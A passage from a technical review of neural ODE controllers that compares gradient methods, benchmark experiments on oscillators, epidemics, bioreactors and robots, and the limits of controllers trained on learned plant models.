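Each of the first three gradients is exact for its own simulation, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes as a surrogate objective. Training on a coarse simulation can lead to the wrong parameter value. With two steps, for example, the simulated cost is lowest at θ = 3, where a single Euler step takes x from 1 to exactly 0, but the true cost keeps falling as θ increases past 3.

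Solving the adjoint equation also introduces numerical errors, because a solver must discretise λ. *A memory-efficient neural ODE framework based on high-level adjoint differentiation* (2022) compares the two calculations for Euler's method. The discretised adjoint equation uses the Jacobian at the state after each step, while backpropagation uses it at the state before. *ANODE* (2019) likens using the later state to backpropagating through a network with its output mistakenly in place of its input. The two calculations agree for a linear system, and for other systems the difference vanishes as the step shrinks. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) adds the condition that the network's activation functions must be smooth enough. When *ANODE* compared the methods on an equation with a known solution, backpropagation through the steps generally gave better results. It is also safer for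 stiff equations, for which *Training Stiff Neural Ordinary Differential Equations with Explicit Exponential Integration Methods* (2024) warns that the adjoint calculation can be unstable.

Backpropagation uses more memory because it needs the states from every step. Checkpointing reduces the storage by keeping only some of the states and recomputing the others during the backward pass, which requires more computation. Chen and colleagues' original method stores only the final state and recovers the earlier ones by running the state equation backwards alongside λ, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

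However, Ainsworth, Lowrey and colleagues (2021) found in *Faster Policy Learning with Continuous-Time Gradients* that this method fails on stabilising controllers. A good stabilising policy brings different starting states to almost the same final state, so the final state retains hardly any information about the start. For example, if the closed loop is dx/dt = −20x, x falls from 1 to 0.000000002 in one unit of time. When the equation is solved backwards from there, a numerical error half that size grows to about 0.5. In a test on a linear plant, the reconstruction was accurate at first but broke down once the policy had learned to stabilise the plant. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore store a smooth curve through the states the solver computes, and Sandoval and colleagues also interpolate the forward path. The equation for λ does not have this problem in a stable closed loop, because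 errors in λ shrink as the solver runs backwards.

### Gradients from trial and error

Reinforcement learning usually treats the plant as a device that accepts actions and returns rewards. *React to Surprises* (2025) explains that policy gradient methods randomly perturb the actions or the parameters and estimate the gradient from the outcomes. In the worked example, trials at θ = 1.9 and θ = 2.1 give costs of 0.464 and 0.404. The slope between them is −0.298, close to the true derivative, but estimating it for one parameter took two simulations.

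One policy that Sandoval and colleagues trained has 337 parameters. Estimating a single gradient by changing them one at a time would take at least 338 simulations, whereas the adjoint method takes one forward and one backward integration. Perturbing all the parameters at once takes fewer trials but gives a noisy estimate, so training must average over many repetitions. Estimating gradients from trials doesn't require equations, however, and works even on a physical machine. Some reinforcement-learning methods now compute gradients through differentiable simulators, so the division between reinforcement learning and adjoint-based training is becoming less sharp.

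### An oscillator and a bioreactor

Sandoval and colleagues tested their method on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₂²) − x₂ + u,  dx₂/dt = x₁

The system starts at (0, 1) and runs for five time units. The running cost is x₁² + x₂² + u², so this J includes control effort. The control must stay between −0.3 and 1, and x₁ must not fall below −0.4. The policy is a network with two hidden layers of 16 units that takes both state variables as input.

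The network's last layer enforces the control limits. It passes its result z through a sigmoid σ, an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and rescales it:

u = −0.3 + 1.3 σ(z)

Every choice of weights therefore gives a permitted command, even before training. The state limit is harder to build in, because the state results from the plant's dynamics as well as the command. Sandoval and colleagues add a penalty to the running cost that depends on the distance z between the state and its limit:

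P(z) = −ln z if z > δ,  P(z) = exp(1 − z/δ) − 1 − ln δ if z ≤ δ

The logarithm rises as the state approaches the limit, so the policy is penalized increasingly before the state crosses it. An untrained policy may well take the plant beyond the limit, where an ordinary logarithmic penalty would be undefined, so the exponential replaces it there. With δ = 0.1, the penalty is 2.3 at a distance of 0.1 inside the limit, 4.0 at the limit and 8.7 at 0.1 beyond it. After each round of training, they reduce δ, or sometimes increase the penalty's weight, until the cost stops improving.

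Without the state limit, the trained policy reached a cost of 2.87. With the limit, it reached 2.953, and the path ran along the limit part of the time. Both costs closely match those that other researchers published for this problem in 1994, so the network found a nearly optimal solution. This is good evidence that the method can solve a small problem with a known answer, although the older method had already solved it.

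Sandoval and colleagues also draw the phase portrait, a map of arrows over x₁ and x₂, for an untrained and a trained policy, and the arrows differ across the whole plane. But the training objective covers only the trajectory from (0, 1), so training tests only the arrows along that path. Far from the path, the arrows depend on how the network extrapolates. The penalty likewise discourages violations only on the simulated path and guarantees nothing for other starting states.

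The second test is a bioreactor with three state variables, the concentrations of biomass, nitrate and a product. The policy sets the light intensity and the inflow of nitrate to maximize the product at the end of the batch. Nitrate must stay below 800 during the batch and below 150 at the end, and another limit ties the amount of biomass to the amount of product. The example shows how to set up a more realistic problem, but Sandoval and colleagues give no final product concentration and no comparison with another controller, so readers can't judge how well the policy solves it.

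### Choosing starting weights

In conventional trajectory optimisation, an engineer can start from a sensible guess at the commands, such as moderate light throughout the batch. With a network, there is no practical way to turn that guess into starting weights, because the relation between weights and commands is a black box. Standard random initialisation keeps the signals inside the network at a reasonable size but doesn't take into account the system being controlled. The first simulated path may therefore be so stiff that it is hard to solve numerically.

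The first training stage of Sandoval and colleagues, the imitation of a reference schedule, has the cost

J_pre = ∫ (π(x(t)) − u_ref(t))² dt

They apply it first to a short time window and then to longer ones, because a stiff policy can cause trouble over the whole period. Training may end in a poor local optimum, so they also recommend several starts, and found that varying the reference schedules worked better than varying the random weights. The best reference came from solving a coarse version of the same problem with collocation, a conventional method that represents the commands by simple polynomials. The neural method thus works best when a conventional solver has already found an approximate solution, which the network then mainly refines and turns into feedback.

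### Faster training for robots in simulation

Ainsworth and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for training. Their method simulates forwards with an accurate solver, stores the path and solves the equation for λ backwards along it. They compared it with backpropagation through Euler steps. Both methods differentiate known dynamics, so the experiments do not measure an advantage over reinforcement learning, although Sandoval and colleagues cite the work as a comparison with model-free policy gradients.

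On a linear plant with a known optimal policy, the new method gave a more accurate gradient than backpropagation for the same amount of computation. In the first of four control tasks, a small two-wheeled robot had to drive to the origin from random positions. Both methods learned to do this, but the new one used less computation. In the second, the controller had to use eight electrodes to push a charged ball along a moving target's path. Over 32 random trials, the new method learned faster, both in running time and in calls to the simulator. The third task was to swing up a pole on a cart in the physics simulator MuJoCo. MuJoCo does not supply derivatives automatically, so Ainsworth and colleagues estimated them from small differences between simulations. Both methods eventually performed about equally well, but the new one needed far fewer evaluations of the dynamics.

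The methods differed most clearly on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, which had to stabilise itself at the origin from a wide range of positions, orientations and velocities. With the same number of evaluations, the new method learned to do this, but backpropagation through Euler steps did not. A quadrotor is unstable, so errors from coarse Euler steps grow quickly and make the gradient inaccurate.

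These tasks do not separate the benefit of the adjoint equation from the benefit of a better solver. Ainsworth and colleagues attribute the efficiency to the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which needs far fewer steps than Euler's method for the same accuracy. Backpropagating through Runge–Kutta steps is also possible and would have been a stronger baseline. Training from many starting states is a clear strength of the robot and quadrotor experiments, because the policy is trained across a region of states instead of along one path.

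### Oscillators and epidemics on networks

Asikis, Böttcher and Antulov-Fantulin (2021), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equation Control of Dynamics on Graphs*, studied much larger systems, in which the controller can act on only some of the parts. Their first system is a random network of 1,024 oscillators, each with its own natural frequency and about six neighbours. The controller has to bring the oscillators into step, as measured by the order parameter r, which is 1 when they all have the same phase and near 0 when their phases are scattered. About 70% of the oscillators receive a control signal.

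Asikis and colleagues drew the starting phases for training from a normal distribution, because phases drawn evenly from the full circle did not lead to synchronisation. Each training round used eight new starting states. The simulations were short at first and gradually lengthened to 40 time units. Rewarding only the average of r allowed temporary losses of synchrony, and adding the minimum of r to the objective gave more stable control. The final tests ran for 150 time units, well beyond the training period.

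The baseline was a published feedback law whose signal is proportional to the sine of each oscillator's phase error. From 100 new starting states, the neural controller achieved about 1% higher r with about 86% less control energy, the integral of the squared control signals. The energy figure depends heavily on the baseline's gain, which Asikis and colleagues multiplied by 10,000 to reach comparable synchrony. They tried several other fixed values but considered more sophisticated ways of adapting the gain outside their scope. A gain that fell as the oscillators synchronized might have used much less energy. The starting states were also fairly easy. Phases spread evenly over one radian, as in these tests, already have an r of about 0.96, so the controller mainly had to tighten and maintain existing synchrony.

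In the second plant, an epidemic spreads through 1,024 communities on a square grid. It starts in the upper right quarter, and the controller distributes a fixed budget of containment measures to keep the peak infection in the lower left quarter low. Asikis and colleagues compared their controller with an even, constant distribution over the driven communities of the protected quarter, with a random distribution and with reinforcement learning:

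| Control | Peak share infected in the protected quarter | Control energy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, protected quarter only | 0.068 | 14,063 |
| Neural ODE controller | 0.078 | 8,357 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.099 | 6,358 |
| Random | 0.210 | 4,689 |
| None | 0.532 | 0 |

The simple constant strategy protected best, and the neural controller came close with 41% less energy. Both strategies use the whole budget at all times, the neural controller because its last layer always divides the full budget among the communities. Energy is the sum of the squared shares, so it falls when the same budget is spread more thinly. For example, 600 units divided evenly over 100 communities give 100 × 6² = 3,600, and over 300 communities they give 300 × 2² = 1,200. The lower energy therefore does not mean that fewer people live under restrictions. Asikis and colleagues attribute the thin spreading after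 the infection wave has passed to this last layer, although they also see it as a possible sign that training favours low energy.

For the reinforcement-learning baseline, they tried three algorithms and several reward designs, and gave the best algorithm, TD3, the same network structure as their own controller. The other two did little better than random control. They still warn that the comparison may be unfair to reinforcement learning without extensive tuning, and they ran it on only one grid from one starting state. In a more informative test, they gave TD3 the weights of the trained neural controller. It kept the peak at about 0.079, and further training did not lower it. The network could therefore represent the better policy, but TD3 had not found it from its own starting point. The exact gradient probably helped the neural controller, since TD3 has to learn from rewards which of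 many earlier actions caused the peak.

### Low energy without a price on it

Neither of these training objectives includes control energy. *AI Pontryagin or how artificial neural networks learn to control dynamical systems* (Böttcher, Antulov-Fantulin and Asikis, 2022) nevertheless reports learned signals that closely resemble optimal ones. *Implicit energy regularization of neural ordinary-differential-equation control* (2021) attributes such results to the combined effect of initialisation and gradient descent.

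This can happen even in the simple system dx/dt = u, where x starts at 0 and the target is x = 1 after one unit of time. Any signal u with an average of 1 reaches the target, and the constant signal u = 1 does so with the least energy. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the signal directly to reduce the squared distance between the final state and the target. Changing the signal has the same effect on the final state at every moment, so each update raises the whole signal by the same amount, and training stops when the average is 1. A signal that starts at zero ends as the constant optimum, with an energy of 1. A signal that starts as 5 sin(2πt) ends as 1 + 5 sin(2πt), with an energy of 13.5.

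The low energy therefore depends on starting near zero and on an objective that is met once the state reaches its target. A network changes the control signal only through its weights, so it follows this pattern approximately. The worked example with J = ∫ x² dt has no such stopping point, and its control would grow without limit.

### Antibiotics, oscillators and a test against replanning

The medical example in Böttcher's 2025 review concerns *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that can take over the gut after antibiotics have killed its competitors. The system to be controlled is a model of 11 groups of gut bacteria whose growth rates and interactions earlier researchers estimated from mouse data. In the simulation, one day of the antibiotic clindamycin and a tiny amount of *C. difficile* lead to a substantial infection after 90 to 100 days. A hypothetical second antibiotic, which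 harms only *C. difficile*, is then available for ten days.

A network with five hidden layers of four units sets the dose as a function of time. The loss is the average abundance of *C. difficile* from day 100 to day 150, plus 0.01 times the average squared dose. The learned treatment suppressed the infection with a loss of 0.061. A constant dose of 1 failed to eliminate it, and its loss was more than ten times as high. This is a weak baseline because nobody tuned the dose. The drug term for a constant dose of 2 would be only 0.04, so a somewhat stronger constant treatment might have come close to the network's result. The learned schedule also uses no measurements from the patient, so it would not change if the bacteria responded differently from the model.

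The comparison on 2,500 oscillators uses a better baseline, an adjoint method that directly adjusts a single control signal, shared by all oscillators, at each moment. The neural controller reached nearly the same synchrony with 0.45% more energy. Its training took 1.03 seconds on average, compared with 74 seconds for the baseline, because the baseline's equations needed very small time steps. This speed advantage was measured on only one system and with one implementation of the adjoint method. Sandoval and colleagues also use an adjoint method to train their networks.

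Böttcher also compares a neural controller with model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of commands, applies the first one and then plans again from the new state. The plant is

dx₁/dt = x₂³,  dx₂/dt = u

and must move from (0, 1) to (0.3875, 0.25) in two time units at the lowest control energy. The optimal cost is 1.55. The neural controller reached 1.56, and model predictive control reached 1.73 and missed the target slightly, ending at (0.38, 0.29). But the planner was minimising a different cost with hand-chosen weights, which included a charge for changing the command, and the simulation contained no disturbances. Replanning is most useful when something unexpected happens, so this test removed its main advantage. Böttcher presents the example as an illustration of the two procedures, which is a fair description of its weight.

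Optimising the distance from the target and the control energy together gave unsatisfactory results on this small problem, so Böttcher left energy out and trained first on x₁ alone, then on both variables. On the sliding block, networks with one hidden layer failed to learn the constant optimal force at any width, although a single bias could represent it. In both cases the difficulty lay in training rather than in what the networks could express. Some designers therefore add a Lyapunov function to the objective, and Böttcher notes that this has improved convergence in one recent example.

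A network's advantage over a strong baseline can be small, as an inventory problem shows, although the problem uses discrete time steps and so involves no differential equation. A firm orders from a cheap, slow supplier and an expensive, fast one. The best established rule costs 23.26 per period, the network's policy 23.13 and the true optimum 23.07. The network improves on the rule by about half a percent, compared with the tenfold advantage over an untuned dose of antibiotic. In neural ODE experiments with known optima, including the Van der Pol oscillator, networks also approach the best solution, and large advantages appear mainly over baselines that nobody had optimised.

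### Noise and errors in the model

Few of these experiments change the plant after training. The most common test is to add random disturbances. *Time-optimal neural feedback control of nilpotent systems as a binary classification problem* (2025) describes 1,000 simulations of a system with four state variables and random noise in one of its equations. A learned feedback policy brought the system to the target, while the precomputed optimal schedule diverged from it. Böttcher added noise to the starting state and dynamics of his two-variable plant and used 100 simulated runs to calculate a band that should contain 90% of new values at each moment. Most test trajectories stayed well within it. Such a band is useful for planning, but it is reliable only if real disturbances resemble the simulated ones.

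Unlike noise, a wrong coefficient in the model pushes in the same direction all the time. In the worked example with equal weights on x² and u², the best policy was u = −x, which exactly cancels the plant's growth. If the real plant grows at a rate of 1.2 instead of 1, the closed loop becomes dx/dt = 0.2x, and the state is 22% above its starting value after one unit of time and more than seven times its starting value after ten. The policy with θ = 2 performs worse in the original simulation but stabilises any plant of this kind with a growth rate below 2. Training on the nominal equation over a short period does not favour it. A designer can account for errors in the growth rate by simulating a range of rates over a longer period during training, or by testing the finished policy on them.

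The solver is another source of mismatch. Böttcher notes that neural controllers usually train with a fixed integration scheme, and that researchers still need to find out how changing the step size or solver affects them in use. A digital controller on a real machine also holds each command until its next update, while a simulated policy may respond at every solver evaluation. Asikis and colleagues tested their controllers with commands at fixed intervals, partly so that no method would gain an advantage by acting more often. They assumed the controller could observe the complete state, and left partial observations, delays and noisy controls to later work.

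## Experiments with learned models of the plant

Engineers often have recordings of a plant but no equations for it. They can fit a neural ODE to the recordings and use it in place of the equations. A policy based on this model works on the real plant only if the model is accurate in the states the policy leads to, and the recordings may not contain those states.

### Planning and policy training

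Training reduces the squared distance between predicted and recorded states, preferably over several steps, so that it also penalizes errors that build up along a trajectory.

One way to use the finished model is model predictive control (MPC), which replans at every control step. Starting from the measured state, a computer searches for the sequence of inputs, within the motors' limits, that minimizes a predicted objective over a short horizon. It then applies only the first input. For a drone, the objective could be the squared distance from a reference path plus a penalty on motor thrust. Each new measurement replaces a prediction, so errors in the state cannot build up for longer than the horizon. However, every search must finish before the next command is due.

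The alternative is to train a policy in simulation, as with known equations, but to use the learned model to simulate the plant. *Model–Based Policies in Continuous Time, States and Actions*, by Massaroli, Poli and colleagues, describes the model as a way to estimate the policy gradient, which cannot be computed exactly without the plant's equations. The trained policy needs no search while it runs, but it depends more heavily on the model than a planner does, because training usually simulates much longer periods.

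### Small errors over a long horizon

Suppose a plant obeys dx/dt = x and the learned model is dx/dt = x + 0.01. If both start at 0, the plant stays there, but the model's prediction grows as 0.01(e^t − 1), reaching 0.017 after one time unit, 1.5 after five and 220 after ten. The error grows because the plant's dynamics amplify any departure from 0. With the stable plant dx/dt = −x, the same model error never shifts the prediction by more than 0.01.

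Massaroli and colleagues derive a general limit. At time t, the error in the predicted state is at most

δ e^(mt)

Here δ is the model's error added up along the trajectory, and m is the most that the rate of change can differ between two states, per unit of distance between them. In both examples m is 1, so the limit on the prediction error after ten time units is about 2,200. This is far too high for the stable plant, because m is the same whether the differences push two trajectories apart or pull them together. A policy that stabilises the plant can therefore keep prediction errors small for a long time, even though the limit grows exponentially.

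The model's errors also affect the policy gradient, because the equation for λ, the sensitivity of the cost to the state, contains the model's derivatives. The gradient therefore depends on the slopes of the learned vector field as well as its values. An error of 0.001 sin(1000x) changes no rate by more than 0.001, but its slope reaches 1, as large as the plant's own slope. A model can thus predict recorded trajectories well and still give a poor gradient. Massaroli and colleagues offer only this analysis, without experiments.

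### How an optimiser finds the model's errors

An optimiser that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost tends to pick one whose cost the model underestimates, so random errors in the model do not cancel out. For example, suppose 1,000 plans would each have a cost of 1 on the real plant, and the model's cost predictions have random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest predicted cost will be about 0.68 on average, although the chosen plan's cost on the plant is still 1.

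The effect is stronger when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose that 500 plans stay close to the recorded states, each with a true objective value of 0.9 (lower is better), and that their prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. Another 500 plans leave the recorded states, each with a true value of 1.2, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest predicted value is about 0.84 in the first group and about 0.59 in the second, so the optimiser will usually choose a plan from the second group, although every plan in the first is better.

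Gradient-based training arrives at the same result gradually:

1. An update changes the policy so that its predicted cost falls, which moves the simulated trajectories.
2. Some of them enter states without recordings, where the model may be too optimistic or too pessimistic.
3. Later updates move the trajectories further into the optimistic regions and out of the pessimistic ones.
4. The predicted cost keeps falling, while the cost on the real plant levels off or rises.

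Pessimistic errors do harm too. The policy avoids the states concerned, so even new recordings made with it will not correct the model there.

### Learning the model and the controller together

One remedy is to keep collecting data with the current policy. *Neural Control*, which places a controller network inside a plant network, runs the controller on the real plant, fits the plant network to the resulting trajectories, trains the controller on the updated plant network and repeats. If the controller has exploited an error in the model, the next run on the plant produces data in the states where the model was wrong.

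The first test used a linear, unstable plant with two state variables and a known optimal control. Each network had one hidden layer of 30 units. After ten rounds from five random starting states, and at most 50 real trajectories, the controller's signals and paths closely resembled the optimal ones. The second test was the cart-pole, a cart that must move to keep a pole upright. Twelve rounds and fewer than 60 trajectories were enough. *Neural Control* compares this with the hundreds or thousands of trajectories that reinforcement learning uses in the literature, but did not run a reinforcement-learning algorithm for the comparison. The experiments also did not include any discrete-time network, so the data efficiency may come from the alternating procedure rather than the differential equation.

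A plot of the learned vector field for the linear plant shows that it matches the true field near the controller's trajectories but deviates from it over much of the rest of the plane. *Neural Control* presents this as an advantage, because the controller doesn't need the model to be accurate elsewhere. This holds as long as the plant stays near those trajectories, but a strong push would move it to states where neither network was trained.

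### Sampling the whole state space

Engin and Isler (2023), in *Neural Optimal Control using Learned System Dynamics*, avoid this problem by sampling training states and inputs evenly from the entire permitted range. Their method, Control with Neural Dynamics, first fits a network to the plant's rates of change. It then trains a controller together with a value function, which estimates the lowest cost still achievable from each state. Along an optimal path, this value must fall at the same rate as the running cost accumulates. Training penalises violations of this condition, known as the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation.

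The simulator supplied the true rate of change for every sampled state and input. A real drone cannot be placed in an arbitrary state, so nobody can collect such data from one, and the experiments test how well a controller can use a learned model under unusually good conditions. Even then, the model's accuracy depended on the network's activation function. On a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, the mean error in the rates was 20.9 with max(x, 0), 8.4 with tanh and 1.3 with sine. Engin and Isler suggest that sine units suit plants whose equations contain sines and cosines. Training on the true slopes as well improved the models of three smaller plants but raised the quadrotor's error from 1.3 to 15.6, possibly because the slopes differ greatly in scale.

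The baselines were Deep PILCO, PETS and ENODE, three reinforcement-learning methods that also learn a model. The first two use discrete-time networks, and ENODE uses an ensemble of neural ODEs. The tasks were the cart-pole and the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the joint between the links.

| Method | Final error, cart-pole | Final error, acrobot | Model evaluations in training, cart-pole |
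|---|---|---|---|
| Control with Neural Dynamics | 0.049 | 1.071 | 1,000 |
| Deep PILCO | 0.146 | 0.284 | 7,057 |
| ENODE | 0.170 | 1.133 | 6,262 |
| PETS | 0.910 | 3.095 | 12,602 |

The new method was best on the cart-pole, but on the acrobot Deep PILCO's final error was about a quarter that of either method based on differential equations. The last column counts simulated steps, so it measures computation, not the amount of data from the plant. The methods differ in many ways besides how they treat time, and Engin and Isler did not try a discrete-time version of their own network.

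Their quadrotor test measures how much accuracy a controller loses when it is trained on a learned model instead of the true equations. From 1,000 starting states around the origin, the drone had to reach a point three units away in each direction. The controller trained on the true equations ended with a mean error of 0.069, and the one trained on the learned model with 0.567, about eight times as much. NeuralOC, an earlier neural controller that used the true equations, had an error of 0.460. A learned model can thus produce a usable controller, but one far less precise than the same method produces with the true equations.

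### Plants with random disturbances

A neural ODE predicts a single future for each state and sequence of inputs. If the plant is random, a model trained on squared error learns the average future, which can hide a risk. For example, if a robot's foot lands on average 1 cm inside the edge of a step, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 2 cm, the model predicts a safe landing, but the foot misses the step in 31% of attempts.

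A neural stochastic differential equation (SDE) adds a second network g for the size of the random part:

ds = f(s, a) dt + g(s, a) dw

*Neural ODE and SDE Models for Adaptation and Planning* models the plant with the stochastic differential equation ds = f(s, a) dt + g(s, a) dw, where s is the state, a is the action and dw is a random increment. An Euler step of length h adds h f to the state, plus √h g times a standard normal random number. The paper first trains f as an ordinary neural ODE. It then freezes f and trains g against a critic network that learns to tell generated trajectories from recorded ones, until the two are hard to distinguish. On a cart-pole with a random force on the cart, the neural ODE's predicted velocities clustered too tightly around the mean, while the SDE's mostly covered the true range. The paper also trained a policy entirely inside each model and ran both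 policies on the actual simulator. The SDE-trained policy nearly matched one trained on the simulator itself, and the ODE-trained policy did much worse.

The larger tests used three simulated robots (a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker) with random changes in joint stiffness or random wind. At each step, a planner simulated at least 1,000 candidate action sequences over ten steps and carried out the first action of the best one. Some versions hid part of the robot's position or velocity. In these, a recurrent network condensed past observations and actions into a latent state, a list of internal variables that stands in for the missing information. The ODE or SDE then described how this state evolves.

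The baselines were soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns without a model, and model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which trains its policy on data generated by seven discrete-time networks. The latent SDE reached the best final performance in every environment over five runs per task. SDE-based planning also needed fewer interactions than SAC on the hopper and the walker, though not on the swimmer. MBPO matched the latent SDE on the fully observed walker but failed completely on the hopper when positions or velocities were hidden.

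MBPO failed because its policy exploited errors in the learned model. An episode ends when the hopper falls, and MBPO's networks could not reliably predict falls from partial observations. The policy therefore settled into states that looked rewarding in the model but ended the episode in the simulator. In the SDE method, the model only proposes actions, and the policy learns from what happens when the robot carries them out. This difference may explain much of the gap between the two methods, and it does not depend on differential equations.

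The experiments also give little evidence about whether continuous time itself helps. MBPO's networks were larger, with four hidden layers of 200 units each, compared with three or four layers of 100 in the neural ODE. More importantly, the neural ODE used Euler's method with one step per simulator step, so its prediction, s + h f(s, a), had the same form as that of a discrete-time network that predicts the change in the state. The measured advantage is due to the noise term, the latent state and the planning procedure.

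### Adapting to a changed plant

The same work tested the method with a longer pole on the cart. The original policy and model compute which state should come next, and an inverse model, a network trained for the new plant, finds the action that brings the longer pole to that state. Training the inverse model requires a model of the new plant, but retraining only the last layer of the old model on 2,000 recorded transitions gave about the same validation error as training a new neural ODE on 500,000.

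Without noise, the adapted policy consistently beat the original one for poles between 1.8 and 3.2 times the original length. Here the baselines did include a discrete-time model, an ensemble of networks adapted in the same way, which performed almost identically. The benefit therefore came from reusing the old model and policy. A policy trained from scratch did much worse, but it had only as many interactions as were used to retrain the model, while the adaptation method needed more to train the inverse model. The original policy also handled longer poles better when trained with random forces, perhaps because they made it deal with a wider range of states.

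### Correcting the model during operation

If a model is wrong in a new situation, measurements can reveal the error while the controller runs. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Favors the Generalization of Neural ODEs*, leave the trained network f unchanged and add a correction:

dx̂/dt = f(x) + L(x − x̂)

Here x is the measured state, x̂ is a running estimate of it and L is a positive gain. Suppose that the plant follows dx/dt = −x + 0.5, where 0.5 is the effect of a wind that was absent in training, and that the network has learned f(x) = −x. Subtracting the two equations gives the behaviour of the gap e = x − x̂:

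de/dt = −Le + 0.5

With L = 5, the gap settles at 0.1 and the correction is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which equals the missing term. Jia and colleagues prove that for any model error of size at most γ, the gap eventually shrinks to γ/L or less. A larger gain L corrects faster but also amplifies sensor noise. When L = 5, a measurement error of 0.1 changes the correction by 0.5. Control engineers have long used such observers, but combining one with a neural ODE is new.

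The proof covers only the present moment. To predict further ahead, the method applies the correction again at each future step with a shrinking gain. With the settings used for the quadrotor, the gain falls to about 37% of its initial value after ten steps. The scheme suits a persistent wind but not an error that depends on where the plant is heading, because the correction reflects only the errors observed so far.

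One test used recordings of an irregularly shaped bottle thrown by hand. The models had to predict its position half a second ahead, roughly half of a recorded flight. With 21 throws for training and 9 for testing, the corrected neural ODE was more accurate than the uncorrected one and than a physical model with a fitted drag coefficient. The test did not include a discrete-time network or any control task, and nine throws of one bottle are a small sample.

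In the quadrotor test, a network with two hidden layers of 36 units learned only the aerodynamic forces, and textbook equations described the rest of the dynamics. MPC was then used to follow a looping path that was not in the training data, with mass, inertia and drag changed by 14% to 40% and a force of 0.3 newtons added along each axis. Jia and colleagues describe their training data as real flight results, but in the appendix they compute drag from a formula fitted to earlier flights, so at least part of the experiment may have been simulated.

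Jia and colleagues compared six models in the planner: the textbook equations alone, with a neural ODE, with an ordinary feedforward network, and with feedback but no network; a network whose last layer adapted during flight; and the full method. The full method followed the path most accurately. All the learned models had the same hidden layers, so this experiment comes closest of these to a comparison at equal size. The neural ODE beat the feedforward network, which Jia and colleagues attribute to training the neural ODE on sequences of several steps and the feedforward network on single steps. A discrete-time network could also train on sequences, so the result supports the training method more than the continuous form.

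### Basins of attraction missing from the data

All these tests either stay fairly close to the training conditions or give the model new data. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model can predict a plant's behaviour in regions of state space that its training data don't cover. This is difficult in systems with more than one stable behaviour. A neuron, for example, may rest or fire repeatedly depending on its initial state, and recordings of a resting neuron contain no firing.

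A system with one state variable is enough to show the problem:

dx/dt = x − x³

Suppose a plant with a single state x has stable fixed points at 1 and −1, and 0 separates their basins of attraction. Every recording starts between 0.5 and 2, so the state always approaches 1. A network can fit these recordings perfectly and still predict that x increases at a constant rate of 0.375, the true rate at x = 0.5, for all smaller x. The model then approaches 1 from every starting state, while the plant approaches −1 from negative ones. No number of further recordings from the same range can reveal this error.

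Göring and colleagues measure such failures in two ways. Their statistical error compares how much time the true system and the model spend in each part of the state space. Their topological error is the share of starting states from which the model ends up in the wrong kind of long-term behaviour or in the wrong place. They prove that if a model misses one stable behaviour, both errors are proportional to the volume of that behaviour's basin. In the example, the missed basin covers half the range of starting states, from −2 to 2, so the topological error is 0.5. The theorem does not cover why a model misses the behaviour.

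Göring and colleagues explain why this happens. They prove that flexible black-box models generally do not learn the unseen basins unless suitable assumptions about the system's structure are built in. Many functions agree in the observed basin and differ elsewhere, as in the identifiability examples above, and training does not favour the right one. In their experiments, the major classes of reconstruction method failed to generalise across the whole state space. Assuming a form for the equation can solve the problem. If the designer knows that the right-hand side is a cubic polynomial, its exact values at four points between 0.5 and 2 determine it everywhere, including the fixed point at −1. However, the assumption must be correct, and for most machines nobody knows such a simple formula.

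The same research group has since proposed remedies for a related problem, in which a parameter of the plant moves outside its training range. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on many versions of a system at once. A few numbers, called features, describe each version, and the network's weights depend linearly on them. After training, the features often track the physical parameter that varied, but the models still fail to extrapolate.

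When tea cools, the room temperature affects only the fixed point, and the cup affects only the cooling rate. A model with a single feature ties these two effects together, so Trede and colleagues give it separate features for the position of the fixed point and for the dynamics around it. A physical parameter also usually affects only a few entries of the Jacobian, whereas a feature in an unrestricted network can affect all of them. Suppose the true rate is −1 at every parameter value p, but the model has learned −1 + 0.05p. The error is at most 0.1 for p between 0 and 2, but beyond p = 20 the model predicts an instability that does not exist. Penalizing such unnecessary dependence reduces this risk.

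Trede and colleagues report accurate predictions beyond tipping points, where a system's long-term behaviour changes abruptly, without data from the new regime. They apply the approach to both neural ODEs and recurrent networks. The remedies are themselves assumptions about structure, consistent with the earlier theorem. They also require recordings at several parameter values, and if a plant's parameters stay the same, they do not reveal a basin of attraction that the recordings never entered.

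### Why control can succeed inside one basin

The theorem averages over the whole state space, but a controller visits only a small part of it. The faulty model of the example system is exact in every state between 0.5 and 2, so a policy trained on it to hold the system at x = 1 will work in that range despite the topological error of 0.5. Feedback helps by returning the plant to this range after small disturbances. The controller in *Neural Control* succeeded in this way with a locally accurate model. Engin and Isler sampled the entire permitted range, so it contained no unsampled basin. The planner for the noisy robots planned only ten steps ahead and kept receiving new data.

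Suppose the plant has a control input u, so that dx/dt = x − x³ + u, and a larger disturbance moves the state from 1 to −0.2. The faulty model predicts a rate of +0.375 without any input, so a planner that penalizes control effort may choose u = 0 and wait. The true rate is −0.192, and the plant moves towards −1. Replanning does not help, because the model makes the same prediction at every step. A test on held-out recordings would also have missed the error, unless some of the recordings began in the other basin.

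The correction used by Jia and colleagues could help here. Once measurements show the state moving the wrong way, the correction approaches −0.567, the difference between the true and predicted rates. The planner can then respond with a positive input, but this works only if the motor is strong enough and the correction arrives in time. The model still has no fixed point at −1, so a designer who studied it beforehand would not learn that the plant can settle there.

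## Road and flight tests of small continuous-time controllers

If a person can demonstrate a task, a designer can use imitation learning to train a controller without a plant model or a cost function. A human drives a car or flies a drone while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Training then adjusts a network until it gives similar commands for the same images. The best-known continuous-time controllers on real vehicles, from a family called liquid networks, were trained this way. In several tests they performed better in new surroundings than other recurrent networks did, but the tests rarely separate the effect of the differential equation from those of wiring, network size and random variation in training.

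### A time constant that depends on the input

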